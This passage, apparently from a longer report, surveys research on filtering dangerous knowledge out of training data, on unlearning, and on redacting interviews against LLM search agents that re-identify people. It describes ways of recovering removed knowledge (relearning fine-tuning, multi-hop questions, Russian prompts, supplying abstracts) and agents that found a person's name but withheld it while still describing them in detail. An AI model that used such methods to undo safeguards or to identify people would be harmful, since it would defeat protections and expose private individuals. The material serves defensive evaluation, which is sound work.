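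The list also removed some people's writing far more often than others'. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets and found that the list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large. One cause is probably that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

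The blocklist was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of the removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. The list therefore mostly removed the kind of page it was meant to, but it also removed many ordinary ones. They expect models trained on such data to work worse for the people whose writing is missing, and they recommend against using blocklists to filter web data.

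Developers can also use a blocklist of websites instead of words. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that excluded 4.6 million web domains and scored other pages by the suspicious words in their addresses.

### The hidden city

A blocklist can also remove too little, because the remaining documents may together imply a fact that none of them states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can piece such evidence together. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, or trained it further, on statements giving the distance and direction from "City 50337" to various known cities. City 50337 was Paris, but no statement said so.

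Knowing a hidden city's distance from one known city, such as 16,900 km from Sydney, places it on a circle. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually shows which of the two is right. To make this harder, the researchers blurred the distances and used no known city within 2,000 km of the hidden one. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 training examples per city.

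The researchers trained ten versions of the model. When asked which city a code name stood for, these models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had worked out. Given a choice between the hidden city's typical food and dishes from neighbouring countries, they assigned the right answer a probability of 57%. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers included up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, so the fine-tuned models had probably identified the cities during training rather than when they read the question.

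This is weaker evidence against filtering than it may seem. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and its food, so it only had to match the code name to the city. If a developer had removed everything about Paris, the model could still have learned the location of City 50337 but not what people eat there.

In another test, the models had to learn arithmetic rules from single examples, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6. They could often write out simple rules, including "add 883", which they had probably rarely seen before. They did worse with more complicated rules, and when the examples mixed two unnamed rules, the models identified the pair only somewhat more often than chance. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, because doing so would take much more complex reasoning.

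GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both, with an average distance error of about 180 km instead of 280 km. The researchers also got similar results from Llama 3 on a logic task. Both GPT models are now very old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the city experiment on a current one. Later experiments show models learning more than is explicit in their training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to behave in general as if it were living in that century. However, that model inferred how to behave rather than recovering a censored fact. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from data that has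 passed a filter.

### Filtering out a whole topic

The best evidence that filtering works comes from models that researchers trained from scratch on filtered text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons, using a blocklist followed by a classifier:

1. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on the topic. The resulting list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group that led the project.
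2. Software searched the training data for these terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and passed immediately.
3. A small classifier read the rest and decided which ones to remove.

The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, because it processed so few documents. The list also requires two technical terms, where C4's requires only one rude word, so it is a rough test of what a document is about.

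The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed every document the list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. For another, they ran the classifier on the documents the list flagged in the final stage and kept the nearly half that it classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed in that stage to 5.0%.

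A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by picking the longest answer, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that models could answer without reading them. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no noticeable loss.

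The filtered models were also hard to retrain. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models typically fail after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but these models were still resistant after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But they were small by current standards, and a larger model might infer more from the remaining text.

Replacing the dangerous text with false information didn't help. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the documents with errors and added the false versions to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

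In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a more modest result from Anthropic. They filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data, and accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But that advantage was only 8.7 points without the filter, so the experiment couldn't show much about a model that knows the subject well. Performance on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly.

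They had compared six ways to detect dangerous documents. Counting names from a list took the least compute, but adding it to their chosen classifier brought no consistent benefit, probably because the classifier already caught most of the documents the list would flag. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules had done best in preliminary tests, but it did badly as a second check on real training data, and the filtered model ended up with slightly more knowledge of weapons than the unfiltered one. The preliminary tests had used documents written by a model, which may have been easier to classify than real web pages.

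### Filtering words within a document

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and can miss short dangerous passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

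Their classifier reads the text on both sides of a word, because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. It also marks whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", not just the medical term. They then tried two treatments. In the first, the model could read the marked words but was never trained to predict them. In the second, they replaced the words with a placeholder, as in a masked document. Some of the hidden words may have been easy to guess, but the training never rewarded the model for guessing them.

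With the placeholders, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of about 30. Both methods became more effective as the models got larger, though even the largest was very small by current standards. With either method, the models scored close to chance on medical exam questions. Filtering tokens made the models slightly worse at biology but did not measurably affect their ability in subjects further from medicine.

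After some training in refusal, the model with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that its ignorance of medicine made this easier, because it only had to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar material. For the same reason, it would probably be hard to train it to refuse questions about one branch of medicine but not another.

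### Putting the missing facts back

A model can use a fact it doesn't know if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this by training the model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

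A search tool can supply the abstract as easily as a user can, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists online retrieval as a limit of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the information with a search tool could read it without the model. That is true of a single fact, but a capable model can also explain what it finds and combine it with other sources. Companies that host their own models could use this weakness to their advantage by letting trusted users connect a filtered model to a restricted database.

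### Making a trained model forget Harry Potter

Retraining a large model without the unwanted text is very expensive, so researchers also try to remove knowledge from finished models, a process called unlearning. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, a well-known early attempt, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Meta's Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearning took about one hour on a single graphics processor, while the original training took more than 184,000 processor-hours.

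To make a model forget the Harry Potter books, Eldan and Russinovich replaced distinctive terms with generic ones. GPT-4 went through the books and suggested replacements for about 1,500 terms, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". They wanted the model to keep the name "Harry" but forget what it is connected with. If the model only learned to write "Jon" instead, a user could swap the names back.

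To do this, they needed to know what a model that had never read the books would write after "Harry Potter studies". They calculated a new score for each possible next word (a higher score means a higher probability):

> New score = G − 5 × max(0, R − G)

G is the score the original model gives a word when it reads the passage with the generic replacements. R is the score from a copy trained further on the books when it reads the unchanged passage. If R is higher than G, the word probably has something to do with Harry Potter, and the formula lowers its score.

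In an invented example, "magic" has a G of 3 and an R of 9, while "law" has a G of 4 and an R of 2. The new score for "magic" is 3 − 5 × 6, or −27, and "law" stays at 4. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the books' original text, but at each point they replaced the correct answer with the highest-scoring generic word. In the real experiment, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to practically zero. Scores on general tests fell slightly, mostly by one or two percentage points.

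These are some of the model's answers before and after:

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Harry Potter? | the hero of J.K. Rowling's novels | a British actor who also writes and directs |
| Harry Potter's two best friends are | Ron and Hermione | a talking cat and a dragon |
| The insult for wizards with non-magical parents is | Mudblood | Mudblood |

The last row is one of a few leaks that Eldan and Russinovich found themselves. They published the model and invited others to look for more. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter and two near misses from ten simple prompts. In one answer, the model correctly traced "muggle" to the Harry Potter books but named Terry Pratchett as their author. In another, it identified "he who shall not be named" as "Voldemar Grunther", a video-game character who doesn't seem to exist. According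 to *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), asking in Russian brought back facts about the books very easily.

Later training can undo this kind of forgetting, even when the text looks unrelated. *BLUR* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on loosely related text that doesn't contain the answers, such as general material about wizards and magic, can restore some of the lost knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) retested this and argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic. If so, developers couldn't prevent the problem just by keeping related topics out of later training data.

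Newer methods have the same weakness. In one kind of attack, researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune it on some of them and test it on the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods. The fine-tuning data didn't include the tested facts, so the model must have kept them.

Users can sometimes recover removed knowledge without changing the model. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several reasoning steps often recovered forgotten facts more easily than direct questions, because related knowledge was still intact. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that earlier conversation or a request to correct an answer could also bring back forgotten facts, though it tested only two fairly small models on multiple-choice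 questions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites research showing that current methods mostly obscure knowledge instead of removing it.

Filtering before training is harder to undo than unlearning afterward. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had unlearned medicine by a leading method. Among the largest models, those filtered with placeholders needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data as the unlearned model to regain normal performance on medical text. Those trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much, so the advantage depends heavily on how thorough the filter is.

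### When to remove the supporting facts too

Removing a topic completely might not stop a model from reasoning about it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, imagine a model that has never encountered tigers but knows what cats and stripes are. If a user explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can then reason about tigers. To prevent this, a developer would also have to remove the concept of stripes, but then the model would no longer understand zebras. This is a thought experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues' results with abstracts in the prompt support its main point.

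A developer who removes a piece of information from training data also needs to remove related facts if they imply it. General knowledge doesn't imply the code to a bicycle lock, so deleting every copy of the code is enough. But a model may be able to derive a laboratory method from standard procedures and a description of the goal. Deleting only the documents that use the method's name would leave most of that material in place, so the filter should cover the topic, including passages that explain the method in other words. A developer can check the result by describing the method without naming it and asking the model to supply the missing steps.

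Removing supporting facts from training data works best when those facts have few other uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Computer security is particularly hard to filter because defenders need to know much of what attackers know. A filter thorough enough to prevent a model from attacking networks might also make it useless for protecting them. When the supporting facts are this useful, or are easy to find online, a company that hosts its model will probably get more protection from checking requests and answers than from removing still more training data.

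## Redaction methods tested against model attackers

A company that hosts a chatbot can check every request and answer, but someone who publishes a redacted interview can't control which models will read it, so the redaction is the only protection. To test it, researchers redact texts about people whose identities they know, let models attack the results and count the people the models still identify. They also have to measure utility, or how much of the permitted, useful information survives, because deleting all the text would prevent every identification but leave nothing to use.

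### Six defences on the same interviews

The *AgentDoxx* researchers tested defences on 143 of their synthetic interviews with real people behind them. They altered the text in five ways and ran 12 attacker configurations on each version, all but one with web search. They also tried leaving the text alone and telling the attacker not to identify anyone. The table shows how often the attackers named the right person, on average and for Kimi K3, one of the strongest:

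| Version | Average | Kimi K3 | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interview | 75.1% | 97.2% | none |
| Entity masking | 62.0% | 85.3% | 0.42% |
| Identifying passages paraphrased | 48.4% | 71.3% | 0.91% |
| Entity masking, then paraphrase | 45.9% | 65.0% | 1.50% |
| Identifying passages removed | 35.1% | 54.5% | 2.64% |
| False details | 34.2% | 56.6% | 0.85% |
| Original, with an instruction not to identify | 21.6% | 7.0% | none |

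These rates are higher than a publisher should expect, because the sample contains only interviews that at least one configuration had already traced to the right person. The differences between the rows are more informative, though they may be slightly too large, since an agent that succeeds once can fail on a second try with the same text.

For entity masking, the researchers used Presidio, a Microsoft tool that relies on named-entity recognition (NER). It found little to mask because the interviews already had no personal names in them. Ordinary wording, such as a description of a job alongside a project and a time period, revealed people's identities.

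The researchers report that at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews. Kimi K3 alone scored 85.3%, so either the other 11 configurations identified nobody whom Kimi K3 missed, or the true figure is higher. The second seems more likely, because with false details, the attackers together identified 69% of the people, compared with 57% for the best single attacker.

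Paraphrasing helps less than removal because it changes the wording but keeps the facts. A search for either "I restore church organs" or "I repair old organs for churches" would find the same few people. The table's comparison is fairly direct because the researchers paraphrased and removed the same kind of passage, chosen by the same model. Removal reduced the attackers' average accuracy to 35.1%, while paraphrasing reduced it only to 48.4%.

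To find these passages, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini the search queries and reasoning from earlier attacks and had it mark the words that had revealed each person's identity. They then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B, to mark similar words in other interviews. Before training, Qwen marked 8.2% of the text, and only a fifth of that matched GPT-5.4-mini's choices. After training, it marked 2.7%, and 77% of that matched. It still missed about half of what GPT-5.4-mini had marked, so a better model could probably protect people more.

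Replacing true details with false ones worked about as well as removing them and changed a third as many characters. A model received a list of true facts about each person, found them in the interview and replaced each with a plausible falsehood of the same type. This stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. It failed elsewhere partly because the model missed some mentions of a fact. Several attackers also found a detail that contradicted their candidate, treated it as a transcription error and named the person anyway.

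The character count understates this method's drawbacks. Unlike a masked town, a false one gives readers no sign that anything has been changed, so a researcher may draw conclusions from it. False details can also lead an attacker to a stranger. That counts as a success for the defence in the accuracy figures, although *AgentDoxx* warns that it only moves the harm to someone else.

### Telling the attacker not to identify anyone

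The instruction gave the lowest average, but its effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and one configuration of GPT-5.6 Terra never gave the right name. Gemini 3.7 Flash still gave it for half of the interviews, and Llama 4 Maverick gave it slightly more often with the instruction than without it.

An agent that withholds the name may still have found it. Of the 989 answers across all configurations that named nobody, 37% came from runs in which the person's name had appeared in the agent's search results, and 58% described the person in detail. One answer gave a research fellow's field, an unusual job title and two institutions, which is enough for anyone to look the person up. Another agent used the person's real name in two of its eight searches, received eight pages that named the person and then returned an empty answer.

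A publisher can't rely on this defence, because the instruction goes to the model and an attacker can leave it out. The defence could help a company that runs a search agent, but the company would need to check the agent's searches as well as its answers.

### Letting a simulated attacker guide the rewriting

An attacker's reasoning can also show a redactor what to change. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, built this into a loop:

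1. One model reads the text and tries to infer personal attributes, explaining which clues it used.
2. A second model rewrites the passages containing those clues, by removing them or making them vaguer.
3. The first model attacks the new version, without seeing the earlier ones.
4. The loop stops when the attacker can't infer anything more, or after a fixed number of rounds.

In one example, a commenter says they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. Masking the 25 protects nothing, because the iPhone came out in 2007 and the rest of the comment still gives the writer's year of birth. In another comment, the writer mentions walking over after final exams to see the "left shark" live. The comment names no place, but the phrase refers to a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona. NER has nothing to mask in that sentence, whereas a simulated attacker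 would flag "left shark" as a clue to the writer's location.

The researchers tested the loop on 426 sets of Reddit comments, using GPT-4 to infer eight attributes, including age, occupation and location. GPT-4 was right 86.7% of the time on the original comments and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked them. With GPT-4 in both roles of the loop, its accuracy was 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. A model built for paraphrasing barely reduced accuracy and damaged the text considerably.

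The attacker's feedback improved protection. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without it, five rounds protected people less than two rounds of the full loop. The loop was particularly good at hiding precise details. GPT-4 named the right city in 24.6% of cases after commercial masking and in 1.3% after three rounds of the loop, though it still named the right country in 46.1%. This is a good result for most people, since knowing the country narrows the search far less than knowing the city.

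Some of the remaining correct answers relied on little more than stereotypes. If someone discusses which shade of lipstick to wear, a model will guess that the writer is a woman even after the rewriting has removed every direct reference to their sex, and preventing that guess would mean removing the topic.

Fifty participants also rated the rewritten comments as more readable than the masked ones (0.89 on average compared with 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1) and more faithful to the original meaning (0.73 compared with 0.47). Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment, even with GPT-4.

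The main weakness of the test is that its attackers couldn't search the web. GPT-4 was also the attacker during both the rewriting and the final test, so the rewritten text may be especially good at defeating GPT-4, though the researchers report similar results with other final attackers.

### Rewriting against agents that search

Li and colleagues tested the loop against search agents, using the 53 real Anthropic interviews that they had traced to a person or a small group. They also developed AURA, which changes the loop in two ways. First, a model with web search reads the interview and lists any details that could identify the speaker, such as an unusual project, in addition to the eight standard attributes. Second, AURA uses the loop only to find which words need to change. It then masks just those words in the original text, generates several sets of replacements and chooses the set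 that reveals least, breaking ties by the amount of information lost.

To measure utility, the researchers listed facts about each speaker's background and facts about what the speaker said, and combined them into 4,758 pairs. A pair counts as kept if a model can still recover both facts, because researchers often want to know what kind of person holds a particular view. In this table, the range covers three attackers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash), and AURA uses GPT-4.1:

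| Method | Interviews traced (of 53) | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Entity masking | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Attacker-guided loop | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes | 8–14 | 72.7% |
| AURA, attributes chosen for each speaker | 0–6 | 72.0% |

Choosing the attributes for each speaker did most to protect people, with almost no loss of utility. This makes sense because a scientist's age and income are much less useful to a search agent than the subject of a thesis. Returning to the original text seems to have preserved more information, but the evidence is thin, since the gain over the loop was 6.4 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 12.7.

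For a single rewrite, the detailed instructions protected people less well than the brief ones, probably because they also specified what to preserve. A publisher who asks a chatbot to anonymise an interview may therefore get very different results from two reasonable-sounding prompts.

Every method in the table that let attackers trace only a few people also lost a good deal of information. *GRASP* (2026) tries to improve this balance by adding a third step to the loop, in which a model scores each rewrite on how readable it is and how much of the meaning it keeps. It then trains a model on pairs in which a later rewrite is better than an earlier one.

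### Scoring what goes and what stays

Many redactors need to protect information other than someone's identity, such as a business plan. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, tested this with 514 texts: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State and 36 student essays. They wrote 187 policies on what to keep secret and broke the texts down into 8,053 propositions, which are the smallest pieces of information that a reader can infer. Each proposition is sensitive if it violates a policy that applies to the text. They then calculated two scores:

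> Security = sensitive propositions removed ÷ all sensitive propositions
>
> Utility = other propositions kept ÷ all other propositions

In an invented example, a policy makes negotiations confidential, and an email reads, "Maria will lead the merger talks in Oslo in May, so she'll miss the staff picnic." The email contains four sensitive propositions: the talks concern a merger, they are in Oslo, they are in May, and Maria will lead them. It also contains two that are not sensitive, that there will be a staff picnic and that Maria will miss it.

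Masking "merger" and "Oslo" in the email removes two of the four sensitive propositions and keeps both non-sensitive ones, so security is 50% and utility is 100%. Rewriting the email as "A colleague is busy and will miss the staff picnic" removes all four sensitive propositions but also hides who will miss the picnic, so security rises to 100% and utility falls to 50%.

The real results show the same trade-off:

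| Redactor and method | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven models, masking | 36–52% | 73–85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one rewrite | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5, one rewrite | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, two rewrites | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| The researchers by hand, lightest version | 62.8% | 85.2% |
| The researchers by hand, heaviest version | 72.6% | 57.5% |

The researchers adapted Staab and colleagues' loop for the rewrites. GPT-5-mini's two rewrites removed the most sensitive information but also removed nearly two thirds of everything else. The researchers did better by hand. Their lightest version kept as much of the other information as the best masking did and removed considerably more sensitive information, though they had the advantage of knowing the benchmark. Their heaviest version led GPT-5 by only about nine points of utility.

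In one Enron email, the sender recommends an employee named Patti Sullivan for an award. GPT-4.1-mini masked her name, but the text still described someone who had worked seven days a week for about two months to cover for a colleague on leave. Anyone in the office would have known who that was. The first rewrite said only that an employee had taken on extra responsibilities during a colleague's absence, but it kept the first names of the sender and the recipient, which the masking had removed. A second rewrite removed them.

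Unlike blacking out words, rewriting a text can also add mistakes. The researchers extracted 4,460 propositions from GPT-4.1's rewrites and found that 150 had no support in the originals.

Redacting text as it arrives, for example in a live chat, is harder than redacting a complete text. GPT-4.1-nano's security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2% when it had to redact each text piece by piece, because a later remark can make an earlier one revealing after the software has already passed the earlier one on.

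### When the evaluator remembers the original

Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether a reader could still infer each proposition from the redacted text. Enron's emails have been public since 2003 and Clinton's are also widely available, so the model may have been trained on them. If it has memorized a fact, it may count that fact as still present after a redactor has removed it.

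This makes the security score too low and the utility score too high. Suppose the evaluator remembers the invented email. In the masked version, it may judge that the talks are in Oslo, which lowers security from 50% to 25%. In the rewritten version, it may judge that Maria will miss the picnic, which raises utility from 50% to 100%. The redactor then seems to have removed less of both the secret and the harmless information than it did.

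Memory doesn't seem to have affected the results much. When the researchers gave the evaluator texts without the evidence for particular propositions, it wrongly judged only 2.6% of those propositions to be inferable. The problem doesn't arise for a publisher working with unpublished documents.

The choice of evaluator made a far bigger difference. GPT-4.1's masked texts scored 36.4% for security with GPT-4.1-mini as the evaluator and 86.6% with GPT-5, because larger models applied a stricter standard for what counts as an inference. Utility fell from 82.0% to 36.8% for the same reason. Masking scored lower for security than rewriting with each evaluator, so the scores are useful for ranking methods, but a figure such as "81% of secrets removed" means little unless the evaluator is also reported.

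The evaluator is also instructed to use only the text and never to guess, while an attacker will guess freely and look things up. The researchers describe their scores as a practical lower bound on security, but an evaluator with these restrictions can easily overstate security.

### What people think a redactor should remove

In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested a more basic skill, choosing which characters to black out. They labelled 200 documents from 11 fields by hand, marking items as mandatory or contextual. Mandatory items, such as passwords, always need redacting. Whether contextual items do depends on who will read the document and why. For example, figures in a quarterly report are harmless unless a heading marks the document as internal.

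When 85 people redacted parts of these documents, they covered 89.4% of the mandatory items and 47.7% of the contextual ones. Some people redacted nearly every contextual item and others hardly any, so a publisher who asks two colleagues to redact the same interview may get two very different documents.

The benchmark's main score allows for this disagreement:

> R-Score = mandatory items covered ÷ (all mandatory items + penalties)

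A partly covered mandatory item counts as a fraction. A redactor can leave a contextual item visible without penalty, but covering only part of it incurs a penalty, as does covering harmless text. Suppose a redactor fully covers three of a document's four mandatory items and half of the fourth, for a total of 3.5. It also covers 80% of a contextual item, for a penalty of 0.2, and a harmless word, for a penalty of 1. The score is 3.5 ÷ (4 + 0.2 + 1), or 0.67.

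Large general-purpose models that could edit the files averaged 0.71, while OpenAI's small Privacy Filter scored 0.58. On the 48 documents that people also redacted, the large models averaged 0.81 and the combined human choices scored 0.77. People lost points mainly by redacting too much and too imprecisely.

This doesn't show that models can now anonymise documents better than people, because a redactor can get a perfect score while leaving every contextual item visible. In an interview, those items are often the quasi-identifiers that a search agent needs. Brynjólfsson and colleagues leave re-identification to a future version. *RAT-Bench* (2026) rightly argues that a benchmark for anonymisation has to measure the remaining risk of re-identification.

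### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker

None of these tests can rule out a better attacker. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It was originally a way to publish statistics from a database without revealing whether any one person was in it. In the version that applies to a single text, a method M changes the text at random, and for any two possible originals *x* and *x′* and any output *z*:

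> Pr[M(*x*) = *z*] ÷ Pr[M(*x′*) = *z*] ≤ e^ε

Pr means "the probability that", e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. The smaller the budget, the less the output can depend on the original.

Suppose an attacker thinks a hidden word is equally likely to be "nurse" or "pilot". If ε is 1, no output can make one word more than e times as likely as the other, so the attacker can be at most 73% sure of either. If ε is 3, the limit is 95%. These limits hold however capable the attacker's model is and whatever else the attacker knows, and no other method in this comparison offers that guarantee.

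However, most methods for text apply the guarantee to one word at a time, and the budgets add up. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, used restaurant and business reviews averaging 209 words. At a budget of 3 per word, the total for an average review is about 625. With that total, the formula allows one original to be e^625 times as likely as another, a number more than 270 digits long, so it guarantees practically nothing about the review as a whole.

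Spreading a small budget over the whole review doesn't solve this. If ε is 1 for the entire text, any two reviews, even a rave about a pizzeria and a complaint about a dentist, must produce every possible output with nearly the same probability, so a reader can't learn much about either review from the output. Many methods use a weaker guarantee that multiplies ε by how different the two words are. This hides whether the original word was "nurse" or "midwife" better than whether it was "nurse" or "pilot".

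Differentially private rewriting can ruin a text even with a generous privacy budget. DP-MLM, one of the best-known methods, replaces each token with a random choice from those a language model rates as plausible there, as *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) explains. When Li and colleagues ran it on the 53 interviews with an ε of 10 per token, no attacker identified anyone, but none of the useful pairs of facts survived. With an ε of 140, the attackers traced 4 to 10 of the interviews and 59.3% of the pairs survived. AURA did better on both measures but offers no privacy guarantee.

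A simplified calculation shows why an ε of 10 destroys so much. Suppose a method picks each word from 50,000 candidates and gives every wrong word the same probability. It can make the right word e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as any single wrong word. But there are 49,999 wrong words, so it picks the right one only 31% of the time.

Words that survive by chance also give a model context for guessing the others. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested this by showing a model three sample texts, each before and after disguising, and asking it to restore a target text disguised with the same method. For reviews disguised with a method called SanText, GPT-4o-mini's reconstructions scored 0.54 to 0.67 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 0.40 to 0.50 for the disguised texts.

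The reviews in the same experiment had ten authors, and a classifier could name the right one for 95% of the original reviews. On reviews disguised with SanText, a classifier trained on ordinary reviews was right 42% to 46% of the time, but one trained on reviews disguised in the same way was right 83% to 86% of the time. Surprisingly, GPT-4o-mini's reconstructions lowered the latter to between 69% and 77%, presumably because they replaced some of each author's style with the model's own. The researchers therefore suggest that publishers run such a reconstruction themselves before release. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash's reconstructions made the authors easier to recognise for the classifier trained on ordinary reviews.

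NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who promises that differential privacy makes re-identification impossible. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge such promises. With text, a buyer should first ask how large ε is and whether the guarantee covers a single word or the whole document.

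### How a publisher can test a text before release

A publisher usually knows who the people in its documents are, so it can check every name an attacker suggests. Outside researchers couldn't do this with Anthropic's interviews. The experiments so far suggest the following procedure:

1. Decide what an attacker might know. A stranger with a search engine, a colleague of the speaker and someone with a staff list need separate tests. The attacker should also know which redaction method the publisher used, since that knowledge nearly doubled the classifier's accuracy on the disguised reviews.
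2. Attack both the original and the redacted text, with several models that can search the web. One of AURA's versions let GPT-5.4-mini trace seven interviews and Gemini 3 Flash none. At least one attacker should be a model that played no part in the rewriting. Each should make several attempts, because results vary from run to run.
3. Read the search results as well as the answers. If the person's name turns up in them, a different model or a patient human may recognise it.
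4. Count wrong names separately from cases in which the attacker names nobody. A redaction that leads agents to name the same stranger with high confidence needs more work.
5. List the facts that readers will need and check that they survive. Otherwise the easiest way to pass the test is to delete everything interesting.

Running the attacks can leak information, because the model's provider and the search engine both receive details from the interview. The publisher can keep those details from the provider by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it still needs to read the search service's terms on storing queries.

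A small test can't prove that a collection is safe. If attackers identify nobody in 53 interviews, the true rate could still be about 5%, which would be more than 60 people in a collection the size of Anthropic's. The publisher should repeat the test when much stronger models come out, but it can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

The first release therefore needs a safety margin against attackers better than today's. If no version is both safe enough and useful enough, the publisher can let approved researchers work with the text without giving them a copy. The *AgentDoxx* researchers are taking a similar approach with their synthetic interviews. They are not releasing the transcripts but plan to let others test models on them through a controlled service.

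## When the law counts a redacted text as anonymous

A publisher who has tested a redacted text knows roughly how often attackers succeed, but also needs to know how much risk the law allows. Privacy law largely stops applying to a text once it is anonymous, so the legal definition of "anonymous" matters a lot. US health-privacy rules offer something close to a checklist, while in Europe whether a text counts as anonymous depends on what a reader could realistically find out.

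This invented paragraph from a hospital record shows the difference:

> The patient makes glass eyes for a living. She broke her hip when a runaway parade float hit her outside her workshop. She lives alone in a small town.

Suppose a hospital removes a patient's name, the dates, her record number and the name of the town from a paragraph about her. The paragraph still contains a rare job, an unusual accident and a hint about where she lives. If a local newspaper covered the accident, a search agent could probably find her name in minutes.

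### The American checklist

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds hospitals, insurers and others who handle patients' records. Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* describes two ways they can de-identify a record. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient, alone or combined with other information. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert uses statistical or scientific methods to conclude that the risk of identification is "very small". Once a record is de-identified in either way, HIPAA's Privacy Rule no longer restricts its use or disclosure.

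The 18 kinds include names, phone numbers, record numbers, dates more precise than a year and most places smaller than a state. According to JD Supra, the hospital must also remove such details about the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The paragraph would fail Safe Harbor if it named the town, but it can say "a small town".

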